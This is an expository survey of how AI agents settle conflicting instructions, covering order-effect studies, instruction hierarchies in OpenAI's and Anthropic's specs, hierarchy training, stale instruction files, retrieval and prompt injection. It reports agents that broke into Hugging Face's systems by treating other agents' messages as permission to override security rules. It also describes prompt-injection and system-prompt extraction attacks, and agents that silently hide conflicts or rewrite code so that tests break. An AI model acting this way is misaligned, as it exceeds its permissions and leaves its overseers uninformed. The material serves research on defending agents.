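Luce's choice axiom, named after the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, gives a condition under which they do. It says that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Each option then has a fixed strength v, and its chance of winning is its share of the total strength in the set S:

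```
P(i wins in S) = v_i / (sum of v_j for all j in S)
```

Suppose the instructions from the operator, the user and a saved note have strengths of 6, 3 and 1. When all three conflict, the agent follows them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Without the note, it follows the operator's instruction 6 times out of 9, or 67%. The odds of it following the operator rather than the user are 2 to 1 in both cases, so someone who had tested only pairs of instructions could work out the three-way result.

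Without the axiom, knowing how often each instruction wins in a pair is not enough to predict which wins among three. Laddha and colleagues give an example with two imaginary models that rank three instructions, A, B and C, differently from run to run. In any conflict, the highest-ranked instruction wins. The first model ranks them ABC in 50% of runs, BAC in 20% and CBA in 30%. The second ranks them ABC in 20%, BAC in 50% and CAB in 30%.

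| Result | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 50% | 50% |
| A beats C | 70% | 70% |
| B beats C | 70% | 70% |
| A, B and C win the three-way conflict | 50%, 20%, 30% | 20%, 50%, 30% |

Testing options in pairs could not distinguish these two models, however many tests were run. But when all three options are present, A wins most often in one model and B in the other. Luce's formula would give both models the same forecast of 41%, 41% and 18%.

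The researchers fitted several forecasts to the real models' choices in conflicts between two sources, then tested them on conflicts among three and five. They scored each forecast on a scale where 0% is the score for guessing evenly and 100% is the score for using each source's actual win rate in each arrangement. For Qwen3-14B without thinking, a forecast based only on the order of the instructions scored 62%, while one based only on a Luce strength for each source scored about 35%. For gpt-oss-120b, the scores were 27% and about 42%, so its choices depended more on the source than on the order, unlike Qwen's.

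Adding the position of the task improved the order-based forecast in every configuration. It then scored 60% to 76% on Qwen 3, 19% to 62% on Qwen 3.5 and only 6% to 32% on gpt-oss, so pairs are a fair guide to larger conflicts for Qwen 3 but a poor one for gpt-oss. Any such forecast is limited because the outcome varied between scenarios and between runs. Even picking the winner observed most often for each arrangement was right in only 44% to 70% of replies.

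### Saved memory against skill files

WhoWins uses trivial choices so that only delivery affects the result. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tests conflicts closer to those in working agents, between saved notes about the user and skill files, which hold a developer's standard procedures. For example, a note records that the user deploys software to api.legacy.com, while the skill file requires api.v2.com. The user asks the agent to start the deployment without giving an address, and the address in the agent's tool call shows which source it followed.

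The benchmark has 52 scenarios, 13 each for conflicts over facts, procedures, output format and permissions. Pandey ran them on three open-weight models, with 1,383 completed runs. In the basic arrangement, the skill file came first, then the memory, then the task. Pandey then swapped the skill file and the memory, which put the skill file next to the task. The table gives the share of decided runs that followed the skill file before and after the swap.

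| Conflict | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 52% → 69% | 81% → 90% | 88% → 97% |
| Procedures | 48% → 76% | 84% → 91% | 94% → 100% |
| Format | 39% → 21% | 32% → 15% | 87% → 87% |
| Permissions | 77% → 95% | 97% → 97% | 28% → 23% |

For facts and procedures, all six results moved towards the source nearer the task. If order had no effect, all six would move the same way only about 3% of the time. That calculation assumes the six results are independent, but the three models ran the same scenarios. Most of the individual shifts are also small enough to be due to chance. For format conflicts, the results on both Llama models moved towards the source farther from the task, and Pandey has no explanation for this.

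The results for facts and procedures are hard to reconcile with WhoWins. Pandey put both blocks in the same region of the context, and in WhoWins, models usually followed the first of two instructions in one system message. This was true even of gpt-oss-20b, which appears in both studies. Pandey wrapped each source in tags that named it, which may lead models to treat the blocks more like separate messages, but neither study tested that.

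On permissions, the order barely affected two of the models. Llama-3.3-70B nearly always took an action that the skill file required and the user's notes prohibited, while gpt-oss-20b usually declined. Pandey also added a sentence telling the models that skill files take absolute precedence. This changed gpt-oss-20b's behaviour far more than swapping the order did, raising the share of permission conflicts in which it followed the skill file from 28% to 90%. The sentence didn't mention safety or permissions, but it removed most of the protection that the user's notes had provided. With the same sentence, Llama-3.3-70B still followed the notes in 17% of format conflicts, and Llama-3.1-8B still didn't favour the skill file on facts or procedures.

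Users would seldom have learned that a conflict existed. In 98.8% of the runs where the agent called a tool, it wrote no text alongside the call. Across all runs, agents disclosed nothing about the contradiction in 89%, mentioned it in 5.1% and stopped to ask in 5.9%. Nearly all the questions came from gpt-oss-20b, and they became less common once the precedence sentence was added. A deployed agent could still mention the conflict in a later message, so the figure for tool calls may overstate how often users would be left uninformed. But WhoWins let agents continue for up to six turns, and a keyword search still found that they mentioned or hedged about the conflict in at most 2.9% of decided replies to pairs.

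### Instruction files and the length of a session

A large experiment with Claude found no sign that position matters. For *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction file included a rule to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, agents wrote this comment in none of 1,669 functions, so any compliance came from the instruction.

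McMillan varied the file's length (25 to 500 lines), the rule's position in a 250-line file, the number of instruction files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. With the rule near the top, Sonnet 4.6 followed it in 67.7% of functions. At four positions further down, the rates were 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0% and 61.8%. These differences could easily be due to chance, and the study was large enough to rule out position effects above about 6 percentage points, but not smaller ones. File length and the number of files made no detectable difference either. The contradictory file didn't lower compliance, which was 63.7% without it and 64.1% with it.

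The odds that the agent would include the comment did fall over a session, by an average of 5.6% with each function it wrote. An agent that started with an 80% chance of including it would have about a 69% chance ten functions later and a 56% chance after twenty.

The decline was much less regular than this average suggests. Compliance fell steeply when the agent built an analytics dashboard but showed no steady trend when it added a login system. In the dashboard task, compliance in component files fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, while compliance in page and layout files stayed high. In sessions with any omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, after which the agent complied about half the time.

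McMillan noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, but it also appeared with Claude Opus 4.6 and in a second codebase. The rule may lose influence as the context grows, or each function without the comment may serve as an example for the next. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Why the studies disagree

The most obvious difference is that McMillan's five-position test contained no rival instruction, so order couldn't determine which of two instructions the agent followed. Order could still affect whether the agent follows a lone rule, and Sonnet 4.6's compliance had plenty of room to change. If a better position added 1 to the log odds of compliance, a rate of 64% would rise to 83%, which the study would have detected. The rise would be smaller and harder to detect if the average combines functions where the agent almost always complies with others where it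 almost never does, as the dashboard results suggest.

McMillan also tested the contradictory file with the rule in the middle and at the bottom of the main file, and again found no effect of position. So the absence of a conflict can't be the whole explanation. But this was a weaker test of order than the one in WhoWins. The contradictory file was always imported at the top of the main file, so the two instructions stayed in the same order. They were also unequal, because the rule asked for a specific comment and said that an audit system needed it, while the contradictory file gave a general preference for clean function bodies. A model that strongly favours one instruction may follow it in either order.

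Distance may matter too. A 250-line file is a single block of text, only about two or three thousand tokens long, so the test provides little evidence about rules separated by many messages.

Finally, order effects vary by model. The strongest all come from open-weight models, and Laddha and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three families they tested. Size alone doesn't seem to remove the effect, since Qwen3.5-122B still followed the first of two conflicting instructions in one message 85% to 90% of the time. Claude's training may make it less sensitive to order, but McMillan's experiment can't show this because it didn't properly reverse the order.

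Other proprietary models do show some order effects. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed, and asked for a neutral summary of each set in all six possible orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. This modest effect was statistically significant on only one of three similarity measures.

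Li and colleagues found a larger effect in GPT-5.2, though only in some languages. On a multiple-choice exam in Chinese, with thinking off, its accuracy varied by 20.8 points depending on which of the four options was correct, compared with 3.6 points in English.

None of these experiments swaps the order of two conflicting instructions in a leading proprietary model. An operator could run that test on its own agent. With the office agent, the operator could pair the email rule with a saved note that allows messages to outside lawyers, try both orders many times, and count how often the agent sends the contract with each order.

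## Which source wins when instructions conflict

A company that runs an agent wants its own rules to prevail over a user's request, and the user's request to prevail over anything written on a web page, regardless of which came first. An instruction hierarchy ranks sources to settle such conflicts in advance. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed one in 2024. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wallace's team trained models on invented conflicts so that higher-ranked instructions would override lower-ranked ones, and that the team did not release the dataset.

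The proposal treats several kinds of attack as the same failure, in which a model follows a lower-ranked source over a higher-ranked one. This happens when a hidden line in a web page redirects an agent, or when a user talks a chatbot into revealing its system message. Agents can also make this mistake without an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, point out that some of the agents had mistaken messages from other agents for permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

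### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The first version, from 2024, had four ranks: platform, developer, user and tool. Mowshowitz commented in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that this ranking could hardly work any other way. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in September 2025 the company moved the rules that no message can override to their own level, called root. The table follows the October 2025 version, which sets out the whole procedure (OpenAI, 2025).

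| Level | Where the instructions come from | What overrides them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | No message of any kind |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Root |
| Developer | Developer messages and some defaults in the Spec | Root and system |
| User | User messages and some defaults in the Spec | Any higher level |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Spec, such as tone | Any higher level, even by implication |
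| No authority | Tool results, attached files, quoted text, the model's own earlier messages | These count as information unless a higher level delegates authority to them |

OpenAI reserves the system level for itself, so the standing instructions a company writes for its agent, including the office agent's email rule, count as developer instructions.

To decide what to follow, the model first gathers the instructions in the Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. Each one takes the level of the section or message that contains it. The model then sets aside any instruction that conflicts with the wording or purpose of a higher one, that a later instruction at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. In WhoWins, by contrast, models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss models, usually followed the first of two instructions in one message.

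In the office example, this procedure puts the email rule above Priya's request, so the agent should not send the contract. The file that exempts certain law firms reaches the model as a tool result, so it can't overrule anything by itself. But the model is also supposed to consider what the company meant by its rule, and the file is evidence of that. Because nobody can recall a sent email, the Spec favours asking before acting on such a file.

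Some tool results have authority because the user has implicitly delegated it to them. For example, when a user asks a coding agent to add a feature, OpenAI expects the agent to act in line with the project's AGENTS.md file and relevant code comments. The agent should follow an embedded instruction that is clearly intended and low-risk, ignore one that is unrelated to the task, and ask about one that might be intended but could do serious damage. In other cases, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its final answer.

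OpenAI issued a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old one and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". He disliked one change, which moved the principle on controlling side effects from root to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. The new version also adds a note that models should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or doing it indirectly. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations and memories as evidence of what people want.

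### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. It names three parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, operators (the companies that deploy Claude) and users. Claude usually trusts them in that order, but the order isn't strict. Users have some protections that operators can't override, and Claude trusts operators less if they give harmful instructions.

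Documents, search results and tool results are not part of this order. Claude should treat instructions inside them as information. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but decide what to do based on the guidance of the operator and user. OpenAI's default for untrusted text is almost the same.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree more about what should guide a model when the ranking leaves a choice open. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company doesn't train models to obey only the instructions they judge good for society, because OpenAI would then be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them. It adds that written rules give outsiders something to criticise and test against. Anthropic prefers to cultivate judgment, arguing that rules fail in situations their authors didn't foresee,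 though it accepts that rules are more predictable and easier to check. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the difference.

In practice the approaches overlap. OpenAI relies on judgment when a model has to decide how much authority a project file has, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives more weight to understanding intentions that instructions don't spell out. Anthropic has a short list of absolute prohibitions. A fixed ranking lets anyone work out the right answer beforehand if somebody foresaw the conflict. It helps less when an instruction conflicts with a fact, which is where the coding agents described below went wrong.

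### Training a model to follow a ranking

A role tag is only a few tokens in the context, so a model has to learn that it matters. Models are usually trained on conflicting instructions for which the right answer is known. Ideally, the same two instructions appear twice with their roles swapped, so the model can tell which one to follow only from the role.

Developers then need a way to score the replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a reply, a grader gives it a reward, and training makes well-rewarded replies more probable. IH-Challenge, a dataset that OpenAI researchers released in 2026, is designed for this kind of training. If code can check whether a reply followed the higher-ranked instruction, the grader can be a short program. Developers then don't have to use a second language model as the judge, which might be misled by the same trick as the model in training.

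Chen and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, examined which kinds of conflict such datasets contain. They divide a task into goals, which specify what to accomplish, and constraints, which limit how. In "summarize this paper in exactly three bullets", the summary is the goal and the number of bullets is a constraint. IH-Challenge and Nvidia's own HieraSuite contain conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

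To fill the gap, the researchers paired text-processing instructions that operate on each other. In one pair, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user tells it to swap upper and lower case throughout the system message. The right reply is the user's sentence, unaltered, inside tags. Each instruction has a matching Python function, so code can produce both the right and the wrong reply:

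```
y⁺ = T_i(u_j)        y⁻ = T_j(s_i)
```

The system message s_i asks for operation T_i, and the user message u_j asks for operation T_j. The right reply y⁺ applies the system's operation to the user's text, and the wrong reply y⁻ does the reverse. Discarding pairs with empty or identical results left 9,544 pairs.

They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which doesn't need a separate reward during training. For each pair, it adjusts the weights θ to reduce this quantity:

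```
loss = −log σ( β [ log(π_θ(y⁺|c) / π_0(y⁺|c)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|c) / π_0(y⁻|c)) ] )
```

Here c is the context, π_0 is the model before training, β is a constant (0.1 in this study), and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the right reply 20 times as probable as before and the wrong reply one-twentieth as probable, the bracket rises to about 6 and the loss falls to 0.44.

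The researchers tested the trained models on four benchmarks of more realistic conflicts. They measured the conflict resistance rate, which is a model's performance under conflict divided by its performance on the same task without one. A model that succeeds 80% of the time normally and 60% under conflict has a rate of 75%. After training, the average rate was 34.3 points higher for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points higher for Gemma4-12B-it. In one test, a project's README file contained an instruction to run an installation command. The original Qwen model tried to run it, while the trained one summarized the project and asked before running the command.

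Surprisingly, training exercises in swapping letter case carry over to README files. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns to treat the higher-priority instruction as a function and the lower-priority one as the data it works on. When instructions didn't conflict, average performance changed little, rising 1.7 points for Qwen and falling 1.1 for Gemma.

Adding the new pairs to part of HieraSuite also beat using that part alone, by 18.0 and 10.5 points. However, the combined set was two and a half times as large, so some of that gain may come from having more examples. In a few cases the trained models did better with a conflict present than without one, a sign of overcorrection. The researchers did not test attacks written to defeat the trained models.

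### How well models follow the ranking

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match the Spec. Training can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the AI security company HiddenLayer measured the gap for 32 model configurations. Their benchmark has 2,323 conflicts of two kinds. In some, the user either asks for something the system message forbids or makes a request that is likely to lead to a violation. In others, the user's request is harmless but a tool result contains an unauthorized instruction.

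Overall compliance with the higher-ranked source ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's task over a tool result only 69.6% of the time. The two groups of tests cover partly different requirements, so the 15-point gap doesn't measure the effect of rank alone. Models that did well on the first kind of conflict did not always do well on the second. An operator who has confirmed that users can't override an agent's rules therefore still has to test whether text in a file can override the user's task.

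Models also follow some rules less reliably than others, which average scores don't show. When system and user instructions conflicted, models did worst at obeying limits on which tools they could call. When the conflicting instructions came from tool results, several models were better at refusing unauthorized actions than at ignoring text meant to change the language or facts of their answers. A warning in the system message that tool results are untrusted helped only some models.

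Longer rankings are harder to follow. The best reported score on ManyIH, a benchmark with up to 12 explicitly assigned ranks, was 42.7%, although that result predates GPT-6. Agents usually need only four or five ranks, but an organization whose agents receive instructions from several departments and from other agents could need more.

Zeng and colleagues show that message roles can have little effect on a model without strong training in the instruction hierarchy. In one set of direct conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, followed the system message over the user 6.8% of the time. When the user's message contained both instructions and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern, the model followed the chief executive's 42.1% of the time. The job titles had more effect than the role tag, perhaps because executives and interns appear so often in ordinary writing.

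Emphasizing the instruction didn't help much. In a version of the test that framed the conflict as part of a task, adding the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" raised compliance from 6.6% to 10.8% on that model, and from 4.9% to 31.7% on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

The researchers had more success with V-Steer, a method that changes the model's computation. It runs the prompt through the model once to find the attention heads in which the user's instruction contributes more to the next token than the system's instruction does. In those heads, it enlarges the value vectors of the system's instruction and shrinks those of the user's. This has much the same effect as changing the attention weights but takes less computation. On the same task-framed test, compliance reached 85.6% for the small model and 92.0% for the large one. V-Steer requires access to the model's internals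 and a way to locate the two conflicting passages, which limits its use with commercial models.

### The outdated instruction file

In all these tests, following the higher-ranked source counts as correct. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) studies a case where doing so leads to a mistake. Developers rarely update instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md after writing them. The paper cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had never changed after the first commit. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's Codex repository told agents to update a document that no longer existed.

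The researchers built 40 small Python projects, each with a working test suite, an instruction file and a feature to add. In every project, the existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file specified another. For example, the code might report progress through a logging system while the file specified print statements. For each of the 16 kinds of convention, some projects swapped which option was in the code and which was in the file, so a model's general tendency to use logging, for example, could not favour either source. Every feature required four or five choices between conventions, which the request never mentioned.

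The two agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each attempted every project four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each disagreement. A script then checked which convention the new code used.

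| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the outdated file, both agents | 90.1% | Not given |
| Choices that matched the code, both agents | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Choices that matched the code, Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Choices that matched the code, Codex CLI | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs in which Claude Code reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs in which Codex CLI reported the conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
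| Runs that passed all tests, both agents | 89.4% | 100% |

Even in the 79 runs where Claude Code reported the conflict, 86.2% of its choices matched CLAUDE.md. In one reply, it listed four existing modules and described their conventions as going "against CLAUDE.md".

In the 80 runs without the sentence, Codex CLI silently followed the file 60 times. In the other 20, it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. In one project, it replaced a named set of column types with plain strings, as the file specified, and the original tests could no longer import the set. With the sentence included, neither agent rewrote any existing code.

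### Why the file prevailed

Xu and Wu blame the instruction hierarchy. Both harnesses put the instruction file in a user message, and the code arrives later as the result of a file-reading tool. Models are trained to rank user messages above tool results so that a stranger's text can't take control. As a side effect, a false statement about the code in the instruction file outranks the code itself. The hierarchy ranks sources by their authority to give instructions, which is a poor guide to their reliability. A tool result may have no authority and still be the best evidence of what a project contains.

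The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Xu and Wu varied only the extra sentence. They never delivered the file as a tool result or put the code in a user message, so they can't separate the effect of the role from that of the wording. The file contains an explicit command about print statements, while the code only shows a habit, so a model that didn't rank its sources might also follow the command.

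The agents' behaviour was also easier to defend than the word "stale" suggests. When a file asks for print in a project full of logging, the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the file is out of date or the team has recently decided to switch to print.

Role can't fully explain which source wins. All 16 kinds of convention reached the model in the same roles, yet Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to store money and how to handle configuration.

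The added sentence's success fits the authors' explanation, but it also fits others, such as the model simply obeying the most specific instruction. The sentence's position may also have helped, because both harnesses put the user's file ahead of the project's file in the same message. A test like WhoWins, which varied only the delivery, could separate these explanations.

The experiment does show that one sentence can reverse the outcome, at least for these two agents. That effect is far larger than the one Zeng and colleagues got from emphasis, but Xu and Wu tested newer models. Their sentence also identifies the conflict and explains how to resolve it, whereas "You must always follow this constraint" stresses one instruction.

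### Rules and descriptions

Instruction files contain both rules and descriptions, which agents should treat differently. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, so the agent should obey it even if the project's history shows that people often skipped the tests. "We use print for progress messages" is a description, so it is wrong if the modules all use logging. Xu and Wu suggest training models to check descriptions against the code, whereas current training treats both kinds of statement as instructions.

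Grammar doesn't reliably distinguish rules from descriptions. "Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command, but its author may only have been describing how the code looked at the time. Claude Code read such lines as rules, so it described the older modules as violations.

The added sentence rests on the opposite assumption, that existing code is right whenever the two disagree. That assumption held in all 40 projects because the file was always the outdated source. But if a team has just adopted a new convention and hasn't yet converted its old modules, an agent following the same sentence would keep writing the old style. An author could avoid both errors by writing either "existing modules use print; if they have changed, follow them" or "new code must use print, even where older modules use logging". Xu and Wu didn't test such wordings.

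Checking also needs a limit, or it would undo the protection that the hierarchy provides. If the office agent has a saved note with an old address for Tom Reyes, the contact record should be able to correct it. But the email rule still applies even if the sent-mail folder is full of messages to outside addresses, or a line in a shared document claims that the company withdrew the rule in June. That line contains no command, so an agent trained only to ignore embedded commands could accept it as fact and send the contract.

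## Retrieved documents, tool results and saved notes as evidence

A false line about the email rule can mislead the office agent only if it gets into the context, and most of a company's text never does. An agent may have access to a hundred thousand documents and read five for a given task, so much of what it does depends on which five it reads.

### From query to context

Retrieval usually has four steps. The harness or the agent writes a query, a search system ranks the stored documents by how well they match it, a cut-off keeps the top few, and the harness copies those into the context. Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026), in *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, describe a common version of the ranking. A separate model, the encoder, turns each text into a vector. The score of a document d for a query x is the inner product of their vectors, the same multiply-and-add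 calculation that attention uses to match queries with keys:

```
score(x, d) = e(x) · e(d)
```

The system then keeps the K documents with the highest scores, where K is a number that somebody chose in advance.

Suppose the office agent's harness searches the shared drive with Priya's request as the query and K = 3. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough here. The first number is high for text about the Halden contract, and the second is high for text about email rules. Priya's request has the vector (0.96, 0.28), and a query about exceptions to the email rule has (0, 1).

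| Document | Vector | Score for Priya's request | Score for "exceptions to the email rule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old draft of the Halden contract | (0.99, 0.14) | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Signed Halden contract | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Handbook page on filing contracts | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| List of law firms exempt from the email rule | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.54 | 0.96 |

With Priya's request as the query, the list of exempt firms ranks fourth and the cut-off removes it, even though it is the only one of the four documents that could change whether the agent sends the contract, or at least prompt it to ask. The useless old draft ranks first because the score measures similarity to the query, and Priya's request doesn't mention exceptions. Setting K to 4 would fix this example, but a real drive might hold thirty more drafts and letters about Halden that rank above the list.

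A harness that retrieves documents once, before the first call, can base its query only on the request. An agent with a search tool can write new queries based on what it reads. Once it notices that the rule conflicts with the request, it can search for exceptions, and the list then comes first in the results. But the agent has to suspect that something is missing, so one that takes the email rule as final will never run the second search.

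### Reasons to keep the cut-off low

Context windows of a million tokens would allow a much higher K, but *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that longer inputs made models perform worse even when they could retrieve the relevant information. Retrieval scores for GPT-6 Astra suggest that length hurts newer models less, but extra documents can also be misleading. *The First Drop of Ink* kept context length fixed and varied the share of documents that were related to the question but misleading. The first small share caused most of the drop in performance. If that pattern holds for agents, a filter that removes half of the misleading documents may help very little.

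Shen and colleagues found a similar problem when agents retrieved records of their own past tasks. Raising K helped up to a point, but performance could fall when long, detailed records filled the context. The researchers also grouped similar records and kept one from each group. Retrieved records matched the new task more closely when the store was larger, but the agent did best with a store of intermediate size. They attribute this to a trade-off between relevance and variety. In the office example, the drafts of the Halden contract are relevant, but they crowd out the list.

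### What a tool result reports

The contact record with Tom Reyes's address, like the report of a healthy server, can go out of date while it sits in the context, and nothing in the text shows that it has changed. The agent can call the tool again, but only if it has some reason to think the answer has changed.

The result also depends on how the agent called the tool. A search of one folder can return "no matches" when the file exists elsewhere, and a test command that covers only one module can report success while the rest of the program is broken. Both results are accurate, but the agent makes an error if it assumes they apply beyond the folder or module it checked. It can normally look up the call in the history, unless the harness has removed it or the agent has copied only the result into a note.

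An agent has to pick a tool before it gets any result, and it knows the tools mainly through their descriptions. Bousetouane lists the usual faults: ambiguous names, overlapping tools, missing argument types, and no clear statement of which tools change something and which only read. If the office agent had one tool called "share" and another called "send", and neither description specified who could receive the file, the agent could break the email rule even if its reasoning showed no intention to send an email.

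Too many tool descriptions can also cause errors. *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (2025), an essay by Breunig, describes a test in which a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B failed a query when given 46 tools but succeeded with 19, although all 46 fitted easily in its context window. This was a single query on a small, old model. The essay also cites a Berkeley leaderboard on which every model did worse with several tools than with one, and every model sometimes called a tool when none was relevant. Larger models were better at ignoring what they didn't need. Outside suppliers write many tool descriptions, which may contradict the operator's instructions.

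### Four ways a context fails

The same essay introduced four terms for problems that arise as evidence accumulates, including context poisoning and context distraction. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Name | What happens | Example in the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | An error enters the context and the model keeps returning to it | The agent records the wrong firm for Reyes, then searches for that firm's files |
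| Distraction | A long history outweighs what the model learned in training | After filing fifty letters, the agent files one that needed a reply |
| Confusion | Irrelevant material affects the answer | A note about Priya's holiday changes the tone of a legal letter |
| Clash | Parts of the context contradict each other | One handbook page allows outside email and another forbids it |

The best data is on answers that models gave too early. Researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce took complete test prompts and split the information over several turns of conversation. Scores fell by 39% on average, and the score of OpenAI's o3, then a leading model, fell from 98.1 to 64.1. The models had received the same information by the end, but they had tried to answer before they had all of it, and those early attempts stayed in the context and influenced the final answer.

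This result also shows how much the categories overlap. Breunig classifies it as clash, explains it as confusion, and could have called it poisoning, since an early mistake persists. The names are more useful as a checklist for reading a transcript than as diagnoses, because one failure can fit three of them. Depending on the details, the remedy may be to delete a wrong answer, shorten a history, or find out which of two documents is current.

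### The Pokémon case

Google's account of the Gemini agent's search for tea supports the core of Breunig's story but differs in some details. The game was Pokémon Blue, and Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, built the harness. The guard accepts any of three vending machine drinks, including lemonade. Google agrees that the agent confused the game with its remakes.

So the error began in the weights, but it is less certain what kept it going. The agent kept a written list of goals, and every 25 turns a second instance of Gemini read the same context and criticized the play, partly to catch hallucinations. Google attributes fixations like the tea search to both the goal-setting and the critic. It uses "context poisoning" for a more severe form, in which false statements about the game have spread through the goals and the summary. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*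 (2025), an earlier post on Breunig's site, describes what would happen if an error like the tea got into the goals list. In his later talk, Breunig presents the tea search as an actual case of poisoning. That is plausible, but Google did not publish the goals list from those hours or test the agent without it.

The post also includes a case from Google in which the agent, with a poisoned context, sometimes let all its Pokémon faint so that the game would return it to a Pokémon Center. It did this despite losing half its money each time, when it could have tried to walk out.

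For the second run, the prompt told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This avoided several errors carried over from other versions, though the agent may also have lost some knowledge it needed. One run with the instruction and one without it can't establish much, but the attempt is sensible because if the false belief comes from training, deleting it from the notes won't stop it from coming back.

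### Saved notes

A goals list is one kind of saved note. Others hold a user's preferences, decisions from earlier sessions, or lessons from past tasks. A note can be a raw record of what happened or a summary that the agent wrote. Shen and colleagues compared the two, mainly with the open-weight model Seed-OSS-36B. Short lessons written by the agent helped more than full records on online shopping and software repair, but full records were slightly better on mathematics. Records of agents at work contain a lot of page text and command output that a lesson can leave out, whereas most of a worked maths solution is useful.

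Their agents had an advantage over the office agent because each stored attempt came with a score for how well it had gone, and the basic version of the memory kept only successes. An office agent rarely finds out whether it filed a contract in the right place. If it writes "contracts go in the legal folder" after a mistake that nobody noticed, the note looks the same as a correct one.

A later session is likely to rely on such a note for several reasons. The session has no record of how the note came about, and the note usually gives a conclusion without the evidence. The coin-toss experiments found that models are poor at judging how much evidence lies behind a summary. Harnesses often load notes at the start of a session in a user message, which a trained model ranks above tool results. The model may also favor the note because of its style. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert,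 2026) cites earlier research in which models preferred text generated by a language model.

Information also becomes less reliable as it ages. Suppose a contact's address has a 1% chance of changing on any given day. A lookup from a few seconds ago is almost certainly right, but a note copied from it 30 days ago has a 26% chance of being wrong (1 − 0.99³⁰). Labelling the note "Reyes's address, from the contact record on 3 March" instead of just "Reyes's address" gives a later session a reason to check it again. Bousetouane describes a memory design that keeps uncertainties alongside facts and goals, and discards most of the rest. Breunig simply turns memory off in his own chatbots, because they mix notes about his work with notes about a project he is doing with his son.

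### Prompt injection

A stranger may also put instructions in a document, web page or tool result to misdirect the agent that reads it, which is called prompt injection. For example, an email might contain instructions for the agent summarizing it to forward the user's other messages.

Language models are exposed to this because they receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Database software can accept a command and its data through separate inputs, so it never runs the data as a command, but a transformer has no equivalent. Role tags and delimiters mark where a document starts and ends, but the same weights process everything, and the model has to infer which instructions to follow. It can't ignore every instruction in a document, since users often want an agent to follow the steps in a file. Bousetouane therefore treats labels and delimiters as a way to reduce the risk,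 not as a complete security boundary.

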